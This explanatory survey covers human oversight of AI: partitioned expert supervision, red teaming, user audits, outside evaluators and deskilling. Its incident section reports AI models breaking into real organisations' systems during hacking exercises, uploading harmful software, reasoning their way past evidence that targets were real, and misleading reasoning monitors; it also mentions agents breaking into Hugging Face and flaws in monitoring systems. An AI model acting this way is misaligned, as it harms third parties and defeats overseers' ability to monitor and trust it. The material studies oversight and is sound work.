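Some questions need more knowledge than any one person has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes a way for specialists to measure an AI's accuracy on these questions without any of them knowing the full answer. The method uses specialists' ability to rule out answers in their own fields. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is.

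Suppose an AI assigns each difficult case to one of four fields: cardiology, neurology, oncology or infectious disease. For each case, the researchers pick one of four specialists at random and ask only whether the illness belongs to that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the correct field, while a "no" rules out one of the four.

The "no" answers are enough to estimate the AI's accuracy. Call the number of options *K* and the accuracy *A*. When the AI is right, it cannot have chosen the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the random choice of specialist makes each of these equally likely to be the one ruled out. The AI therefore picks the ruled-out option at a rate of:

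*r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)*

Rearranging this gives the accuracy:

*A = 1 − (K − 1) × r*

With 800 cases, the specialists will say "yes" to about 200 and "no" to about 600. If the AI chose the ruled-out field in 60 of those 600, then *r* is 0.10 and its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70 per cent. As a check, an AI with 70 per cent accuracy would be wrong on 180 of the 600 cases, and in a third of those, or 60, it would have chosen the field that a specialist had ruled out.

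Ruling out one option gives less information than knowing the answer, so the estimate is less precise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 77 per cent. To match the precision of *n* correct answers, the researchers would need this many ruled-out ones:

*(1 + (K − 2) / A) × n*

With four options and 70 per cent accuracy, researchers need nearly four times as many "no" answers from specialists as cases with a known correct answer to reach the same precision. With 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy, they need 71 times as many. They can recover some precision by also using the cases where a specialist said "yes". In the medical example, combining both kinds of answer narrows the interval to roughly 65 to 75 per cent.

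The estimate depends on choosing specialists at random. If the researchers instead asked people to rule out the most tempting wrong answer, the AI would choose ruled-out options more often and the estimate would be too low. If 120 of the AI's 180 mistakes were on that answer, its estimated accuracy would fall from 70 to 40 per cent.

If specialists were wrong about 5 per cent of the options they ruled out, *r* would rise to 0.13 and the estimate would fall to 61 per cent. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they suggest extending the method to allow for this.

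Yin and colleagues used no specialists in their experiments. They created the "yes" and "no" answers from existing answer keys, so they tested the mathematics rather than specialists' judgement. On summaries of medical papers, ruled-out answers gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8 per cent, close to the 70.4 per cent from ordinary answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, ruled-out answers gave 10.8 per cent and ordinary answers 19.4 per cent, a gap consistent with the expected loss of precision. The researchers also used ruled-out answers to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which found agents that beat several designed by hand.

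The method lets a multidisciplinary team judge an AI that no member could judge alone, but nobody has to understand the AI or learn from the others. The method also identifies only some mistakes. In the medical example, the "no" answers reveal 60 wrong diagnoses and leave about 120 undetected.

Yin and colleagues suggest finding bugs the same way, by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product to confirm that the fault is not in their part. This would work if a bank's assistant misquoted an overdraft fee because of one outdated document. But suppose the document is correct for business customers, the search tool works as designed, and the assistant's instructions don't include asking what kind of account the customer has. Each engineer could reasonably say their own part was working, and together they would rule out every part. To find the fault, they would have to work out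 how the parts fit together.

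## How do organisations investigate systems already in use?

Organisations investigate their systems by attacking them, listening to user complaints, reconstructing incidents and letting outsiders inspect the systems. Each practice has uncovered faults. But managers sometimes ignore the findings, and investigations now produce more records than people can read.

### Who is on the red team, and who listens to it

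Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) argue in *Organization Matters* that the main obstacles to red teaming are organisational. They interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Eleven said that testing began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding would mean an expensive delay. One participant's team found an architectural flaw in a weather-prediction system, and the defending engineers had no way to fix it. The managers were furious and ordered the red team to stop. Another participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the team should let the defenders win.

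The testers often had little standing in their organisations. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. One company gradually moved the job of reviewing AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom managers thought less likely to quit.

Some teams also had little freedom to choose what to look for. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive keywords and tried to make the chatbot produce them. An engineer at an online shop said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the testers gave vague and inconsistent answers.

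Bringing in experts did not always help. The psychologists who advised one company on an AI therapy product knew about therapy but not about how people behave with a chatbot. The questionnaires they used were sound, but users found them confusing or tiresome when an AI asked the questions.

The seventeen interviews show how a red team can find a fault without anything changing as a result. They cannot show how common any of this is, because the sample is small and some participants were recruited through others. Several participants were also university researchers.

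### Is red teaming security theatre?

Security theatre is a display that reassures people without making them safer. Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether red teaming for generative AI was an example. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) similarly argue in *Security practices in AI development* that companies' safety claims have become acceptable because the companies visibly carry out tests, although the tests cannot guarantee safety.

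Part of their case comes from ordinary software. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁴⁰ possible paths, or about 1.1 trillion, so testers can try only a sample and have to assume that the rest behave similarly. A language model accepts any text at all, which makes the problem worse. Even a perfect record on a random sample leaves a good deal of room for failure. If testers see no failures, then with 95 per cent confidence:

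*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tests*

Even if 3,000 tests find no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in ten million conversations. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a red team's attacks are not meant to resemble it.

Testing a system already in use can reveal faults, but it cannot prove that none are left. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team tested ChatGPT Agent after its release and found two new security flaws. The team at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but by combining its knowledge of cybersecurity and AI agents, it built an attack that worked about half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found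 several new vulnerabilities.

The ChatGPT Agent case does not prove that mixed teams do better, since no team made up only of cybersecurity specialists tried the same task. But it is a fair answer to the criticism that red teaming is theatre. That criticism is justified when a company presents a passed test as a guarantee, or when the boss wants the defenders to win, but not when the red team finds a vulnerability and the company fixes it.

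### Faults that users find

Users will encounter some of the failures that testers miss. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that when a tall picture contained a white face and a Black face, the site's automatic preview often showed only the white one. People began posting test pictures, swapping the positions of the faces or changing the clothes to rule out other explanations. Twitter had checked the system for bias before launch but had not found this problem.

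Twitter's researchers then ran a larger, systematic test and published the results in 2021. The system favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points relative to equal treatment, and women over men by 8. The company largely stopped using it. The users whose posts prompted the test had been right about the bias, but their posts could not show how large it was, because people share striking examples, not dull ones.

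Shen, DeVos and colleagues described such cases in 2021 as everyday algorithm auditing. Users have an advantage over a professional team because there are far more of them and they know things about their own lives that the team may not. But they see only the system's outputs. A bank's customer could report that its assistant had misstated a fee, but not which part of the system caused the error.

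Researchers have built tools to make users' reports more useful. In 2022, Lam and colleagues tested one, IndieLabel, with 17 people without technical training, who used it to audit software that flags abusive comments. Each person rated some comments, and the tool predicted how they would rate many more and showed where those predictions differed from the software's results. Participants found problems that formal audits had already reported and others that had received less attention, such as the software flagging slurs that the groups they target now use for themselves.

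A more recent tool, WeAudit, helps people compare the outputs of generative AI and discuss what they find with other users. Deng and colleagues tried it in a three-week study and then interviewed industry practitioners, who said the reports contained information they could act on. This is encouraging, but the interviews don't show that the reports led to fixes. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers seldom drew on research with users.

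### Reconstructing an incident

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The exercises had fictional targets, and the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic took these statements at face value and at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models.

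Two months later, in a longer assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, the records of what models wrote and did, found no others as serious.

The investigators used four methods, each with a known weakness:

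- **Reading the model's written reasoning.** Models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour.
- **Stopping the transcript partway and asking the model questions.** The answers changed with the wording.
- **Translating the model's activations into words.** The tools can make things up, and their output is hard to interpret.
- **Editing the transcript and running the model again from that point.** The edited situation may not be realistic, and the model may simply carry on with what it was already doing.

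In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it from there. The investigators showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time, and asked whether each piece came from a real system. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as real, whereas the original model had clearly recognised such evidence as real only 1 per cent of the time. Asking the question may explain part of that gap, since the original model did not address the matter in 27 per cent of cases. It cannot explain all of the gap, because in the other 72 per cent the original model described the evidence as part of the simulation.

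The editing experiment was stronger evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had acted as it did because it thought nothing was real, evidence that its target was real should have stopped it. When the investigators added such evidence at one decision point, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. The model abandoned its original route in every run only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

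Anthropic concluded that in these incidents the models read evidence in ways that justified continuing (biased reasoning) and pursued the task even when this could do harm (recklessness). The balance between the two differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that it was allowed to attack. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it realised its mistake. When the investigators reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped by luck.

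It is still unclear whether Mythos 5's reasoning was sincere. Admissions of possible harm appeared in 27 per cent of its answers when it was told that the answer was a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Some of its answers also contradicted each other. Interpretability tools gave only weak evidence of a mismatch between what it wrote and its internal state. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions more than these tools, because researchers have more experience with that kind of evidence, even though both depend on the model reporting honestly. The experiments that changed the evidence do not depend on honest reporting, so they seem more informative in this case.

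Anthropic did not find a single root cause either. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from training, but it did not become more common as training went on. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always wrote first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet.

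The investigation illustrates why it helps to treat a deployed system as more than a model. Anthropic says an isolated network would have prevented the incidents, and none of the instructions stated which systems the models could attack. The July report covered only these faults in the arrangements around the models, and it took weeks of experiments to show that something was wrong with the models as well. Anthropic was also investigating itself, which is one reason it has engaged METR to investigate the same incidents, initially for eight weeks.

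### What outsiders are allowed to see

Outside evaluators have often had little more than black-box access, the kind one human team had when it failed its auditing game, but their access improved during 2026. From February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. The researchers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that could not specify what OpenAI had removed.

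Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more generous arrangement in October, meant to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

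OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors, each with a much narrower job:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
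| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; selected models and records; pre-approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That one training run, in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
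| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The post also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main reason to have assessors.

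The restrictions on talking to staff may matter more than they seem to, because assessors can't ask for documents they don't know exist. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

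On these terms, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly better for finding things out, though it is too new to have produced published findings. Neither company has solved the problem of independence, since each still chooses its examiners.

### More records than anyone can read

Investigators with more access also have more to read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside team that investigated OpenAI afterwards had three members and six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident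 or hard to understand.

The problem is worse when the system consists of several AI agents that pass work to one another. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built such systems and used them in their own work. The interviewees disagreed about what transparency meant. One wanted logs for following the agents' communication step by step. Another thought developers needed that detail but ordinary users needed a summary. Others mainly wanted people to be told what the product could not do.

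A complete log sounds like the safest choice, but it grows quickly. If every agent can talk to every other, and each pair exchanges *m* messages during a task, then *n* agents produce:

*messages = m × n(n − 1) / 2*

If every pair in a group of ten agents exchanges 20 messages, a reviewer has 900 messages to read, which takes five hours at 20 seconds each. With 20 agents, there are 3,800 messages, which take about 21 hours. Reading only one agent's messages would save time, but Naik and colleagues note that failures in these systems often come from how agents interact.

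A summary is easier to read, but whoever writes it must decide what to leave out. If an AI writes it, people must trust one opaque system to describe another. In Anthropic's wider search, an initial filter selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years, so there was no realistic alternative to using AI. But AI reviewers can be misled. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

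### What the rules ask for

The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework recommends that organisations make decisions about AI risk with teams that vary in discipline, experience, expertise and demographic background, and that they document who took part. It also recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system, with advice from users and outside specialists where necessary. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

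Ren and colleagues found that testers who worked closely with developers tended to attack in predictable ways, a problem that the framework's advice about independent assessors directly addresses. The evidence for the framework's advice about varied teams is weaker, because the average benefit of diversity in research on teams is small. A company could follow both recommendations and still order the red team to stop, because the framework is not legally binding.

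Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding, and it is about the people who supervise a system in use. It applies to high-risk systems, which include most AI that decides whether someone gets a loan or a job interview. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
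- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it safely

For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

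As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states had to approve the change.

The power to override a system is easy to provide, because a developer can build a stop button. Over-reliance is much harder to prevent, as Jain and colleagues found when they tried explicit warnings. Even if a bank trains its loan officers, warns them about over-reliance and gives them full authority to overrule the model, they might still approve nearly everything it recommends.

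## Does relying on AI help weaken people's own understanding?

People who let AI do a task for them usually learn less than people who do it themselves, but those who ask the AI for explanations can learn just as much. It is less clear that experts lose skills they already have.

A loan officer who approves whatever a model recommends gets no practice in assessing applicants. People learn difficult work partly by getting it wrong and finding out why. If AI takes away that practice, the officer, who is there to catch the model's errors, may eventually be unable to recognize them.

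This outcome depends on how much practice is lost. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that a tool for checking work weakens people's unaided performance only if it reduces their learning enough, relative to how fast they forget. In its simplest form:

*skill next year = skill this year − skill forgotten + skill gained from practice*

Suppose an auditor has a skill score of 100, loses a fifth of it each year and regains 20 points through practice, so the score stays at 100. If an AI tool halves the gain from practice to 10 points, the score falls to 90 after one year and 82 after two, and approaches 50 over time. Separate training worth 10 points a year would prevent the decline.

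### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, describes the most relevant experiment for people who check AI's work. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

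*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such research, reports that the programmers with the assistant scored about 50 per cent on average and the others about 67 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check AI-written code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people to debug, which is plausible, though they did not test it separately.

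They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
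| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The highest score also comes from only two people.

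The experiment took about an hour, and no participant needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect that AI agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant, would reduce learning further, but they did not test any.

### What happens when the help disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from late 2026. The researchers ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people and presented the results at a conference in October. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

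*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that people who had used a chatbot solved 57 per cent of the final fraction problems, against 73 per cent for those who never had it. They also skipped almost twice as many. However, the researchers had screened out people who performed badly, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass that screening by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 667 people, tested everyone's ability before anyone received help. The AI group again solved fewer problems at the end, but the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The evidence is therefore stronger that people did worse than that they gave up more easily.

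About 61 per cent of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and their scores fell furthest, according to The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*. This group had done as well as the others on the first test, so a difference in ability probably does not explain the result.

The AI users probably did worse because they had got used to not trying, while the others had warmed up on 12 problems. Ten minutes with a chatbot cannot have made people forget how fractions work. Nobody's pay depended on their answers. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects build up over months of use, but their experiments lasted about 15 minutes, too short to test this.

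The design of the help also matters. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom were given one of two AI tutors. A chatbot that could give answers raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users later did 17 per cent worse in an exam than students who had never had AI. The other tutor, which guided students through each problem, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not harm exam results.

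Some studies have found that AI help improves unaided performance. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews the experiment, notes that the gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. People who had asked the AI to write text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Shen and Tamkin found the same pattern among programmers, and both findings share a weakness, which is that participants chose how to use the AI.

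### Do experts lose skills they already have?

Students and programmers who rely on AI may fail to acquire a skill, whereas deskilling, in the strict sense, means losing a skill one already had. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

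In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Other changes could explain the fall, however. The clinics carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience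 could lose a skill in three months. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

The results with AI also raise doubts about whether the doctors lost skill. When they used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. A heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill would mainly lower the rate without AI. This is only weak evidence, because the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could be due to chance.

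A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
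| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but the trial does not show that they learned from it. The doctors with the lowest rates did few examinations in the last period, which raised the average. The improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors.

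The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Their trial also can't rule out a fairly large loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

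A better test would introduce the tool to different teams at randomly chosen times, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes for tools that check work. Researchers could then compare, in the same month, teams that had used it for different lengths of time, because outside events such as a suspended screening programme would affect them all. In a reply to letters in the same journal, Budzyń and colleagues now describe their study as a source of hypotheses.

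In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a decline in one skill need not be harmful. A doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps may examine the bowel more completely or judge better which growths matter. This argument is reasonable when the tool is reliable and someone else can catch its mistakes, but it is much weaker when the person using the tool is responsible for catching them.

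### Why people may not notice

People are often poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their test:

1. Participants rate how well they understand how each of 48 things works, such as a zip or a can opener, on a scale from 1 to 7.
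2. They write a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work.
3. They answer a question that requires understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
4. They rate their understanding again.

Participants rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this may be partly because people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who has learned which prompts get good answers from a chatbot could easily make the same mistake.

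Michael Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to explanations of AI. People who read the explanations felt that they understood a model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation. People understood well what was stated in the explanations they considered easiest, but drew wrong conclusions about what was left unsaid. For example, a reader might understand a chart that correctly shows age to be a lending model's most important input, but wrongly assume that the model favours older applicants.

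Beginners may be most at risk. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites a study in which novices gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. However, people sometimes notice when they have learned less. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI rated their own learning lower than the programmers without it rated theirs, and some said they had been lazy.

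### Illusions of understanding in science

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett think that whole fields of research could make this mistake. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, begin with the fact that scientists depend on one another's knowledge. People who hear that scientists understand a phenomenon report understanding it better themselves, even if they have learned nothing about it. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who treat AI as a knowledgeable colleague are open to three illusions:

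- **Explanatory depth:** a scientist whose model predicts something with 97 per cent accuracy believes she knows why it happens.
- **Exploratory breadth:** researchers favour questions that AI can help with, and come to think that these are all the questions there are.
- **Objectivity:** researchers believe that AI has no point of view, or represents everyone's, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

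In "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research", Messeri and Crockett warn of a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less". They present good evidence that individuals overestimate their own understanding. Their claim about science as a whole is a forecast, and they offer no measurement showing that a field understood less after adopting AI. They recommend more diverse teams as one remedy, but the average advantage of such teams is small.

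The psychologist Daniel Heck (2026) is less worried about such illusions. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, he points out that every scientific explanation is incomplete, since the world has more causes than anyone can list. Scientists who treat their explanations as provisional and try to prove them wrong are therefore not deluded just because their understanding has gaps. To expose vague ideas, he recommends stating predictions before collecting data and writing theories as formal models.

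This works well against the first illusion, because writing a formal model resembles the step in Rozenblit and Keil's test that made people lower their ratings. It helps less with the second, because a researcher can register a prediction and test it rigorously without noticing the questions that nobody is asking.

### Practices that preserve skill

The simplest practice is to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with other designs that make people stop and think, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most, so a company that chose its tools by user satisfaction would probably reject them. The experiment measured decisions made with AI, not skill afterwards. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors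 Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports two problem-solving studies in which people who stayed mentally involved while AI helped them did better on their own later, though the design cannot show that their involvement was the cause.

Asking for explanations takes extra time. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who asked only about concepts took 2.5 minutes (13 per cent) longer than those who had the AI write everything, and people who questioned the AI about its code took 4.5 minutes (23 per cent) longer. A busy programmer may not want to spend that time. Software could also prompt people to think about what they are delegating. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback of this kind reduced how much people delegated to an assistant.

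Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work or practice in simulations with the AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. Doing real work without AI can make results worse in the short run. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which an employer who keeps a less accurate person involved loses output now but builds that person's skill.

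The Norwegian figures allow a rough estimate of how much harm patients would suffer if doctors practised without AI. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would suffer little harm. The inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of patients with AI and 31.9 per cent before they had it. If they examined 100 patients without AI, they might miss polyps in about eight patients in whom they would have found them with it. Practising on simulated cases would avoid that harm, but a hospital would have to pay for the doctors' time.

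## Could people be made more intelligent in time?

People probably can't be made more intelligent in time unless AI development stops for decades. Existing methods raise intelligence by a few IQ points at most. The methods that might do much more would work on embryos, and a child needs 25 years or more to become a researcher. Some people who worry about AI still want to start trying, because they doubt that people with today's abilities can make superintelligent AI safe, even with better software.

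### The case for smarter researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect superintelligent AI built with current methods to kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that alignment looks solvable but far beyond today's researchers. They worry mainly that researchers cannot tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. Alchemists had the same problem, but their mistakes did not kill everyone, whereas a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

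Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would catch themselves rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it really does. They prefer enhancing people to asking AI to solve the problem. Like the cyborgists, they think an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous, and they add that people could not check its answer. They call humans "pre-aligned" because enhanced people would have ordinary human emotions and motives. They concede that such a group might try to seize power. As safeguards, they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

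*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* argues that enhanced people probably could not keep pace, and compares the idea to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. It argues that enhancement could help only if governments first halted AI development and many enhanced researchers then had years or decades to work.

The claim that greater intelligence would cure overconfidence has little support. In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether people who did well on cognitive tests were better at seeing their own biases. They were not, and if anything were slightly worse. No one in the study was as intelligent as John von Neumann, so the result does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but it gives no reason to think that a higher IQ would be enough.

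### Would enhancement raise or lower the risk?

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) asks whether human intelligence amplification would make a catastrophe from AI more or less likely. He works on amplification himself and thinks it would help. His shortest argument is a reversal test. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, he says, and today's level is unlikely to be the best possible one, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. He admits this is not a proof. Someone who thinks clever people are the ones building dangerous AI would reject the first premise.

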